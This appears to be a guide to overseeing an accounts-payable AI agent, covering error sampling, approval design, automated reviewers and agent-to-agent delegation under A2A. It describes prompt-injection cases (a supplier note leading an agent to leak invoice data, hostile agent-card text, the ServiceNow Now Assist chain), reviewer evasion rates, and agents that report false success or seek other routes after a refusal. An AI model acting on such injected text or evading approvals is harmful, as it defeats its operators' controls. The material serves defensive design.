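The size of the sample depends on the error rate that the company wants to detect. If 1% of invoices are wrong, each one the clerk picks has a 99% chance of being right, and a sample of *n* invoices contains no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that probability must be no more than 5%:

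*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 299

This formula assumes an unlimited supply of invoices. With 2,000 invoices, 20 of them wrong, 277 would be enough, so 300 is a convenient round number. Reviewing 300 a month means checking about 14 each working day, which would take 25 hours a month at five minutes each.

| Invoices sampled from 2,000 | Chance of finding an error if 20 are wrong | If 5 are wrong | If 1 is wrong |
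|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| 300 | 96% | 56% | 15% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 83% | 30% |

A sample can reveal a problem, but it will miss most errors. If 20 invoices were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. When the clerk finds one, the company should search the rest of the month for similar invoices, because agents' failures tend to cluster. Sampling is also weak protection against a rare but expensive mistake. A sample of 300 would miss a single payment to the wrong account about 85% of the time, so sampling cannot replace the payment service's check of each account.

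The figures assume that the clerk notices every error in the sample. By the formula above, a clerk who overlooked one error in five would need to review about 373 invoices for the same 95% chance. Clerks are more likely to notice errors if they work out the correct entry from the documents before they see the agent's version. Code should choose the sample after the agent has finished, and the sample should include emails that the agent set aside as not being invoices.

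## Deciding which actions need approval

A clerk who checks a sample of payments each month may not find a wrong one until after the money has gone. Actions that are costly or hard to undo therefore need approval beforehand from someone or something other than the agent. People who get too many approval requests stop reading them, so the company has to choose carefully which actions to ask them about.

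### Sorting actions by consequence

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. The harness first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The lists depend on whether someone can reverse an action and how much damage it could do.

A company can judge how much damage an action in a business process might do by asking how much money is involved, whether anything goes outside the company, and whether the action commits the company legally. An agent can act without approval when the action changes nothing. Software can approve or block an action when the test is a fact that code can check, such as an amount or an account number. A person should decide when approval depends on judgement or the possible loss is large.

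| Action | Can the company undo it? | Amount | Outside recipient | New legal commitment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None | No | No | Agent |
| Record a matched invoice | Yes, with a correcting entry | Up to the order's amount | No | No | Software limits |
| Send a standard payment notice | No | None | Yes | No | Software limits |
| Send an email the agent wrote | No | None | Yes | Possibly | Person |
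| Pay a matched invoice | Until the payment date | Up to $5,000 | Yes | No | Software limits, if the company's trial supports it |
| Pay a larger invoice | Until the payment date | Over $5,000 | Yes | No | Person |
| Pay an account for the first time | Until the payment date | Any | Yes | No | Person |
| Renew a subscription | Often not | Any | Yes | Yes | Person |

Changing a supplier's bank details is not in the table because the agent has no tool for it.

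*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a shorter rule: the agent should ask a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. In accounts payable, the agent would have to ask before sending every routine payment notice, because sending an email is irreversible. An agent's estimate of its own success is also weak evidence, because agents often report success on tasks they have failed.

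The company should not leave the sorting to a model either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 use tools' descriptions to sort them into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. In a simulation of rules that blocked a whole category, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. A person can sort the accounts-payable agent's nine tools in less than an hour.

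### The case for asking a person

A person approving an action may know things that no system records, such as that the company is about to drop a supplier. They can also judge whether a new commitment is worth making, and the company can identify who made the decision. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to require human approval at significant points in an agent's work, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Each required approval also limits how much the agent can do on its own, since it cannot continue until a person decides.

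Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share would be higher in accounts payable, because most invoices end in a payment.

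### Consent fatigue

NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval leads to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The log then shows that a person approved the action, although nobody really considered it. NIST compares consent fatigue to an attack on sign-in systems in which a thief sends approval requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one.

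The best data come from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

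The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approval requests with an automated reviewer. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

Participants in Yan's study did better. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. The session was short and the descriptions of each action were in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result.

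Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn approvals off. Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to the incidents in 80 of 290 reports. The accounts-payable clerks should therefore not be able to turn off approvals themselves.

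Software should not use clerks' past approvals to decide which approval requests to skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving requests out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

### How much companies already delegate

Many companies already let AI do more without human approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said their organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so at least 21% must have reduced approval without being able to audit everything. The true share is probably larger.

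Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells security software that limits what systems can reach, so it benefits from concern about this gap. The 70% figure does not mean that these organisations let agents do everything unsupervised. For example, only 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision.

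Replacing an approval with an enforced limit can be sensible. But only a quarter of survey respondents said that defining exactly what an agent may do was one of their two main controls for AI.

### Alternatives to asking each time

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approved in advance | An unsuitable approach, before work starts | Wrong values in a suitable plan, and cases the plan did not anticipate |
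| Fixed limits in the payment service | Every payment that breaks a written rule | A payment within the rules that the company did not want |
| Second model as reviewer | Many unusual actions that no rule covers | Some dangerous actions, including ones it mistakes for authorised |
| Delayed execution | Errors that someone notices before the deadline | Errors that nobody looks for, and harm that happens at once |

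#### Approving a plan

People seem to examine plans more closely than single steps. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another method, not because the plan is dangerous, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue.

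Approving an agent's plan is useful only if software prevents the agent from departing from it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. A company could approve one plan for all routine invoices and review it whenever the process changes.

Asking each employee to write standing rules seems to work less well. Some of Yan's participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and decided on everything. Yan's study does not establish why, but setting the rules may have made people feel protected. The company's finance and security staff should set the limits and leave clerks to decide the exceptions.

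#### Using a second model

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that the testers caught. Both missed another 110. On this evidence, a reviewing model is a much better use of money than asking people about every command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer that allows or blocks the agent's actions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or tool results, where an attacker could hide instructions. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check examines them. Together, the two checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

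The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. In accounts payable, it could treat "keep invoice processing running" as permission to renew the document-signing subscription.

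A reviewer that doesn't see tool results would also be poor at catching payment fraud. The purchase order and the supplier's record arrive as tool results, so the reviewer could not tell that an account number was wrong. Giving it these records would help, but would also expose it to any hostile text they contain.

A determined attacker can also look for requests that the reviewer allows. In Apollo Research's tests with synthetic attacks, Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The payment service should also enforce its limits whatever the reviewer decides.

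The reviewer can pass suspicious actions to a person, but the person may still make a bad decision. In one of Yan's groups, a model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

#### Delaying the action

Scheduling payments at least a day ahead lets clerks cancel one that fails a check or that a colleague questions. The delay does little harm if the invoice is not yet due. The company could also hold outgoing emails for an hour, because it cannot protect confidential data that the agent has already disclosed.

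A delayed payment goes ahead if nobody responds. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an unanswered approval request either ends the action or leaves it on hold. The company should use delays for routine payments and require explicit approval for the exceptions.

A refusal also has to cover later attempts at the same action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after someone denies permission. If a clerk rejects a payment, the payment service should block any payment of that invoice until a person releases it. Otherwise, the agent could resubmit the payment to another clerk.

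### What an approval request must contain

A request needs to give the action's effect, the resource it changes, its destination, and the reason a person has to decide. OpenAI recommends the first three of these instead of just naming a familiar application. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can undo the action. For the 38 office chairs, the request could look like this:

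| Part | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Pay $7,980.00 on 14 December. You can cancel until 11 December. |
| Resource | Invoice INV-20417 for order PO-1042. The warehouse received 38 of 40 chairs. |
| Destination | The supplier's existing account, which the company has paid before |
| Reason for asking | The amount is above the agent's $5,000 limit |

Code should fill in these details from the finance system and the payment service, because an agent that writes the request itself could mistakenly describe a wrong payment as a correct one. Approval produces a one-off token that covers only these details, so any later change needs a new approval. If the request arrives through MCP's feature for asking for input, the harness must also make sure that a person, not the model, answers it.

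*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of a request matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

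The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
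| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the change in unsafe approvals could plausibly have ranged from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people miss errors and feel overwhelmed when they review long records of an agent's steps. An approval request should therefore show the four main facts first and link to the documents behind them. The approver also depends on the software to find the relevant facts. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks what went into each file, detected 107 of 120 violations.

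Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real approvers would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and Hossain and colleagues expect that approving out of habit would then become the main danger.

### The approval load for 2,000 invoices

Suppose the agent makes eight tool calls for each invoice. It reads the message, looks up the supplier, order and receipt, checks the payment status, records the invoice, schedules the payment and emails the supplier. At 2,000 invoices a month, requiring approval for every call would produce 16,000 requests. Five of the calls only read data, so requiring approval for just the other three would reduce this to 6,000.

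Suppose that 5% of invoices are above the $5,000 limit and 2% come with new bank details. If the agent asks for approval only for these, it makes at most 100 + 40 = 140 requests. The total is lower if some invoices meet both conditions.

| When the company asks | Requests a month | Requests each working day | Clerks' time a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 16,000 | About 762 | About 148 hours |
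| Every call that changes or sends something | 6,000 | About 286 | About 55 hours |
| Large invoices and new bank details | At most 140 | About 7 | About 11 hours |

The times for the two longer lists assume 33.2 seconds a request, the median for the best design in Hossain and colleagues' study. At that rate, asking about everything would take almost three-quarters of the 200 hours needed to process the invoices by hand. The 11 hours allow five minutes for each large invoice and a 15-minute phone call to each of ten suppliers, assuming the 40 invoices with new bank details come from those ten.

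A clerk would also have to approve emails that the agent writes itself. If 3% of invoices needed such an email, the clerk would have 60 more drafts to read. Standard notices that code fills in would not need approval.

At least 1,860 invoices would be paid without anyone approving them, so fixed limits, the checks on each record and the random sample have to protect those payments. A fraudster who guessed the threshold might send several invoices for $4,900 each, so the payment service should also limit each supplier's weekly total. If the clerks have time to spare, the company could lower the threshold to cover the largest 10% of invoices instead of 5%, which would bring the maximum to 240 requests, or about 11 a day.

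The company also needs to know whether the clerks still read the requests. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. The company could add five false requests a month, for example with an account number that does not match the supplier's record. The payment service would block these even if a clerk approved them. The clerks should know that such tests happen but not which requests are tests. If they rejected all 60 in a year, the company could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of requests like these.

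## Letting agents hand work to other agents

A clerk who receives an approval request for the 38 office chairs may want to know what happened to the other two. The invoice agent could email the supplier or, if the supplier runs its own agent, ask that agent. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025, defines how one agent finds another, hands it a task and receives the result.

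### When a second agent is worth having

An ordinary tool call is simpler than delegation when a request has fixed inputs and a predictable answer. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how it delegates work to another agent. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the invoice agent would see the published description of the supplier's agent and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

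| Job | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | Tool | One fixed question with one answer |
| Check a delivery date | Tool, if the supplier offers an API | No discussion needed |
| Find out why a supplier billed for missing goods | The supplier's agent | May take hours, follow-up questions and records that only the supplier can search |
| Read suppliers' emails without access to payments | A second agent of the company's own | Keeps dangerous permissions apart |

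A second agent also adds another place where the work can go wrong. If the invoice agent and the supplier's agent each handled 95% of disputes correctly, and their errors were independent, both would be right in about 90% of cases. The company can test its own agent on past invoices, but it usually can't test a supplier's agent this way.

Few suppliers offer such an agent yet. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) reports finding 310 public agent cards, the files in which A2A agents describe themselves, in a search of 36.1 million internet domains. Some companies keep their cards private, so the count understates how many use A2A, but an accounts-payable department will probably still have to email most of its suppliers. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) mentions a debate among developers over whether A2A solves a real operational problem or just adds another layer. An email would work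 just as well for one question about two chairs, but A2A makes more sense if the company has dozens of disputes a month with the same few suppliers.

### One exchange with a supplier's agent

In this example, the supplier has billed $8,400 for 40 chairs, and the invoice agent asks the supplier's agent about the two that did not arrive. The exchange follows version 1.0 of A2A, which appeared in March 2026.

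#### Fetching the agent card

The invoice agent's harness downloads the card from a standard location on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Here is a shortened card:

```json
{
  "name": "Supplier billing agent",
  "description": "Answers questions about invoices and orders",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
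    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "invoice-query",
    "name": "Invoice queries",
    "description": "Explains or corrects an invoice line",
    "tags": ["billing"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "...", "signature": "..." }]
}
```

A full card also lists the ways to sign in and the formats the agent accepts. The harness should take the supplier's web domain from the supplier's record in the finance system, not from an email or a web search.

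#### Verifying the signature

Two copies of the same card can differ in their spacing or in the order of their fields, and a signature made for one copy would not match the other. The supplier therefore converts the card to a canonical form, which every program produces in exactly the same way, before signing it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure:

1. Remove the "signatures" field, because a signature cannot cover itself, along with certain fields that hold only default values.
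2. Sort the remaining fields by name, write numbers and text in a standard way, and delete unnecessary spaces. The rules come from an existing standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.
3. Write a short header that names the signing method and the key.
4. Encode the header and the card, join them with a full stop, and sign the result with the supplier's private key:

   signature = Sign(private key, encode(header) + "." + encode(canonical card))

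The result is a JSON Web Signature, a common format for signed data. To check it, the harness converts the card it received to the canonical form and tests the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone has changed a single letter of the address since the supplier signed the card, the test fails.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that it hasn't been altered since, but not that the holder is honest or competent, or even that the key belongs to the supplier. The header may include a web address where clients can download the public key, so a fraudster could sign a false card with their own key and link to that key. The company should get the supplier's key separately, for example when it signs the contract, and accept only that key.

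The specification makes signing optional and only recommends that clients check a signature. In AG2, a software kit for building agents, developers must turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Ghumare urges developers to start with checking, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you".

#### Authenticating

The card lists the sign-in methods that the supplier's agent accepts, such as OAuth. The harness gets a token from the supplier's authorization server and attaches it to every request. The token should work only with the supplier's agent.

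Normally someone first has to register the invoice agent with each supplier, exchange a secret and keep it up to date. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes a draft internet standard that would avoid this. The invoice agent would identify itself with a web address on the company's domain, where the supplier's authorization server could find the agent's details and public keys.

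#### Sending the message

The harness sends the question:

```http
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.supplier.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
Authorization: Bearer <token for the supplier's agent>
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "INV-20417-query-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Invoice INV-20417 bills 40 chairs on order PO-1042. We received 38. Please credit the other two or give a delivery date."
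    }]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

The role "ROLE_USER" marks a message from the client, even when the client is another agent. Without "returnImmediately", the request would stay open until the task finished or paused, so a question that takes hours to answer would time out. If the version header is missing, the supplier's agent must assume the older version 0.3.

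This message leaves the company just as an email does, so the same approval rules should apply. A retry after a lost connection could also produce two credit notes, because the specification allows the receiving agent to use the message ID to recognise a duplicate but does not require it to.

#### Following the task

The supplier's agent replies with a task ID and a state. A2A defines nine states, including one for "unknown".

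| State | Meaning | What the company's harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The task is under way | Wait |
| Input required | The other agent has a question | Answer from the company's records, or ask a clerk |
| Auth required | The other agent needs permission for something | Ask a clerk |
| Completed | The other agent reports success | Check the result |
| Failed, canceled, rejected | The task has ended without success | Refer the invoice to a clerk |

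The harness can follow the task by checking its status at intervals, keeping a connection open, or giving the supplier's agent a web address to send notifications to. Checking every 15 minutes takes only 32 requests over an eight-hour day and doesn't require the company to accept incoming connections. Notifications suit a company with many open tasks, but its software has to verify where they come from and handle duplicates.

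The harness also needs its own deadline for paused tasks. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, found that the protocol doesn't set one. A disputed invoice could stay unpaid indefinitely while each agent waits for the other.

#### Receiving the result

A2A calls the output of a task an artifact. The finished task might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "task-7731",
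  "contextId": "ctx-208",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "credit-1",
    "name": "Credit note",
    "parts": [{
      "data": {
        "invoice": "INV-20417",
        "credit": "420.00",
        "currency": "USD"
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

A credit of $420 reduces the invoice to $7,980, which matches the 38 chairs in the warehouse. The company should treat the artifact like an emailed credit note, as untrusted data that has to pass the usual checks. The "completed" status is only the other agent's report, and the credit may not exist in the supplier's accounts.

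### When the other agent needs permission

Suppose the supplier's agent will not issue the credit until it has seen the warehouse's record of the delivery. It can pause the work by setting the task's state to "auth required", with a message explaining what it needs. The harness passes the request to Maria, the accounts-payable clerk. She can grant access to that one record, refuse, or suggest something else. It may be simplest to send a copy of the record, which gives the supplier the facts without access to the company's systems.

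The pause means only that the supplier's agent has asked for permission. AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification that forbids agents from treating the change of state as authorization for any operation. A2A also does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, so the software that issues the permission must define these. An agent must not assume that a credential it gets during one pause covers later messages, even within the same task. If Maria lets the supplier's agent read one delivery record, the agent can't treat her answer as permission to read the next one.

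#### Keeping credentials out of the chain

The supplier's agent may pass part of the work to a third agent, such as one run by the freight firm that delivered the chairs. If the freight firm's agent needs permission, its request can travel back through the supplier's agent and the invoice agent to Maria.

Maria's credential should not return by the same route, because every agent that relays a message can read it. If she sent an access token back through the chain, the supplier's agent could copy and use it. The specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that needs it, over a secure connection. For example, Maria could sign in on her company's page, and the company's authorization server could then send a token straight to the freight firm's agent. If a credential has to travel through the chain, the specification recommends encrypting it and making it usable only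 by the agent that asked for it.

Some products put credentials in messages. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a gateway rule, written for A2A version 0.3, that looks for a second access token inside the message. Sending a token this way is less risky between two agents that trust each other than in a longer chain, but a company that uses such a rule should check that the receiving agent never forwards the message.

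DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) suggests letting agents present verifiable credentials during the pause. These are signed statements from an independent body. A freight agent could use one to show that its operator holds a transport licence. The company would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

### Imitation cards and hostile card text

An attacker can copy a genuine card and change only the address, so that the invoice agent sends its questions, and perhaps its token, to the attacker. Ghumare reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing. The fake card's name, description and skills look right, so a person reading it might not notice the difference. Checking the signature against a key the company already holds would expose the change.

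Attackers can also hide instructions in a card's descriptions or sample requests. A client agent often reads these when deciding where to send work, so the instructions can influence it before it contacts anyone. A signature does not help if the card's owner wrote the instructions. The best protection is to keep the card out of the model's input. Ordinary code can read the address and sign-in method, and a person can review the rest once. As with tool descriptions, the harness should keep a copy of the card and block the agent it describes if the card changes.

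A card can also be false. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the skills it lists are only the owner's claims, which A2A has no way to verify. A fraudster could sign a card for a "tax compliance" agent, collect confidential invoices and return invented results without breaking any rule of the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent body sign each claimed skill. This would help clients choose an agent, but it would not guarantee how the agent behaves afterwards.

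Software can catch many manipulated cards. *We Have All the Cards* divides ten kinds of manipulation into those that influence which agent a client chooses, those that misstate what an agent can do, and those that evade checks. The researchers planted such attacks in real cards and built a checker called SecCard, which combines fixed rules with a language model. With the best model, SecCard caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards.

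Those are good results, but most alarms could still be false. If 10 cards in a catalogue of 1,000 were malicious, a checker with these rates would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 17 harmless ones. An attacker who knew how the checker worked might evade it more often than the planted attacks. For a company that deals with agents from a dozen suppliers, a fixed list of approved agents and keys is simpler and safer.

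### A weak agent that recruits a stronger one

An agent with few permissions can still do serious harm if it can call on one with more. Aaron Costello, then head of software-service security research at AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this in Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow's widely used business platform. Now Assist uses its own method for linking agents, not A2A, but the same problem could arise with either. In Costello's test:

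1. A user with few permissions created a support ticket and hid instructions in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it.
3. The hidden text told the agent to copy the contents of another ticket, which the attacker was not allowed to see. The text also suggested finding another agent if it could not do this itself.
4. The platform found a second agent that could read and change records. That agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

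The attack worked because the agents used the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email records outside the organisation.

The platform's default settings made this possible. Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each could discover the others. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings that November and quoted Costello, who said this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation.

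AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, so it benefits from the publicity. Costello also ran the attack in his own tests, not on a real company's system. But the demonstration is convincing because it used agents that ServiceNow supplies, and ServiceNow did not dispute it. Costello recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and dividing agents into teams that each do one job.

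For the same reason, a company has to count an agent's permissions together with those of every other agent it can call. An invoice reader with no payment tool can still cause payments if it can ask a payment agent to make them. The earlier review of dangerous combinations should therefore treat each agent that the invoice reader can call as another of its tools, with all that agent's powers.

### Authority that grows or loses its origin

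After several handoffs, an agent may have more authority than the person who started the task granted, and the last agent may be unable to tell who that person was. Researchers examined both problems in 2026.

#### A limit that rose from €120 to €9,000

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a chain of four participants for medical reimbursements. A client program sent a request to the patient's agent, which passed it to a hospital's agent, which passed it to an insurer's agent. The patient's agent authorised a payment of up to €120. Each participant signed its own requests, and a separate protected record of the authorisation travelled down the chain.

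The researchers tried 15 attacks, such as changing the amount, impersonating a sender and resending an old request. The system rejected 14 of them. The attack it accepted added permission to approve the reimbursement to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The insurer's software checked that the right participants appeared in the right order, but not whether one of them had gained new permissions. The test covered only that check, and an outsider without the secret key could not have used this attack to get past the whole system.

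In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest but had valid keys. It raised the limit from €120 to €9,000, and every check passed because the system protected the authorization with an HMAC, a code calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, because both need the same key. The insurer's agent could tell that someone with the key had produced the record, but not that the patient's agent had approved those terms. If the patient's agent had signed the record with a private key that only it held, the hospital's agent could not have changed the amount without invalidating the signature.

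The full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, which hardly matters next to the seconds a model often needs to respond. Donno and colleagues left out network delays and used a short, fixed chain with invented data. Their result still shows that a trusted intermediary can change the terms even when every message has a valid signature.

#### A request from nobody in particular

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the A2A specification itself. They used language models to turn its text into a formal model with 37 states and 76 possible transitions, then searched that model for attacks. After removing a duplicate, human experts confirmed 11 of 15 candidates. All 11 would work even if every agent followed every rule and used every optional safeguard. When the researchers gave a language model the specification without the formal model, all nine attacks it suggested were wrong.

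One flaw is that each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. In the chair dispute, the freight firm's agent would receive a request from the supplier's agent, with no information about Maria. If the freight firm's agent then asked for permission, the request would reach Maria through the invoice agent and appear to come from her own company's software. She could not tell who had originally asked for access. A compromised supplier's agent could exploit this to collect credentials meant for others.

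A context ID groups related tasks into a conversation, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification does not define who owns that conversation. If another customer of the supplier learned the invoice agent's context ID, it could start a task in the same conversation and receive answers based on the company's dispute. It could also plant false statements for the supplier's agent to use later.

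These flaws are gaps in the rules, not break-ins at real companies, and a careful developer can close them without waiting for a new version of A2A. Lotfi and colleagues reported them to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on the specification. Meanwhile, the company should ask each supplier whether its agent ties every conversation to one customer, and reject any request for permission that does not name the agent behind it.

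### Shrinking authority at each handoff

The remedy for growing authority is a rule that no agent can pass on more than it received. If A₁ is the set of things the first agent may do, A₂ what the second may do, and so on, then every step must satisfy:

Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ

In the chair dispute, access to the warehouse's records could shrink like this:

| Participant | May read | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | All delivery records | She changes jobs |
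| Invoice agent | Delivery records for current suppliers | The task ends |
| Supplier's agent | The record for order PO-1042 | 5 p.m. today |
| Freight firm's agent | The date and quantity on that record | 5 p.m. today |

Software has to enforce the rule, because an agent's statement about its own access can be false. There are several ways to do this.

#### A new token for each agent

The company's authorization server can issue a new, narrower token at each step through token exchange, the OAuth method that gave the invoice agent its token to act for Maria. The token that reaches the warehouse system can list everyone in the chain: Maria, the invoice agent, the supplier's agent and the freight firm's agent. Lotfi and colleagues recommend such a signed record, and credentials that only the intended agent can use.

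AGNTCY has outlined a token that would also name the A2A task, the permitted actions and the resource, but its software does not issue one yet. One obstacle is that an A2A request has no field for the skill it uses, so the supplier's agent has to work out from ordinary text whether the invoice agent is asking for an explanation, a credit or a cancellation. A gateway also has no skill name to check against its rules. AGNTCY suggests that the sender declare the operation in an extra field. This declaration should only reduce the sender's permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain permissions just by claiming them.

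#### Transaction Tokens

Transaction Tokens, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), preserve the details of the original request as it passes through a company's own systems. When Maria's request arrives, a token service replaces her access token with a short-lived, signed token that records who asked, the purpose, and details such as the invoice number and a limit of $7,980. Each agent and program sends this token along with its own request, and the payment service checks the request it receives against the signed details. If an agent along the way changed the limit in the token to $9,000, the signature would no longer match.

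This would have stopped the hospital's agent in Donno and colleagues' experiment, as long as the agent could not sign tokens itself. But Transaction Tokens work only among systems that trust the same token service, so they suit a company that divides invoice work among its own agents and would not normally extend to the supplier or the freight firm.

#### Credentials that an agent can only narrow

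Donno and colleagues also point to macaroons, a kind of credential that researchers described in 2014. An agent can add restrictions to a macaroon without asking anyone, but cannot remove them. The warehouse system starts with a secret key, K, and calculates a code for the basic permission. Each new restriction produces a new code from the previous one:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, "read delivery records")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order PO-1042 only")
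- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 5 p.m. today")

The invoice agent passes on the permission, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The supplier's agent can use s₂ to add a third restriction for the freight firm. It cannot remove the second one, because that would require s₁, which nobody can compute from s₂. The warehouse system has K, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check the result.

The HMAC caused trouble in the medical experiment because several agents shared the key. With a macaroon, only the system that finally grants access needs the secret key K. A thief could still use a copied macaroon within its limits, and the scheme does not by itself record which agents handled it.

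No single method covers the whole problem yet, so a company should keep its chains of delegation short. The question about the chairs includes only an order number and a quantity, and it gives the supplier's agent no authority. If the company sends a copy of the delivery record, no other agent needs access to its systems.

### Authorising purchases with AP2

A2A can carry a message in which one agent agrees to buy something from another, but it does not define how a seller can tell that a person authorised the purchase. A separate standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced with PayPal and other companies in September 2025, covers this. AP2 produces signed statements, called mandates, that go with an ordinary card or bank payment, but it does not move the money itself.

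The original design has three kinds of mandate:

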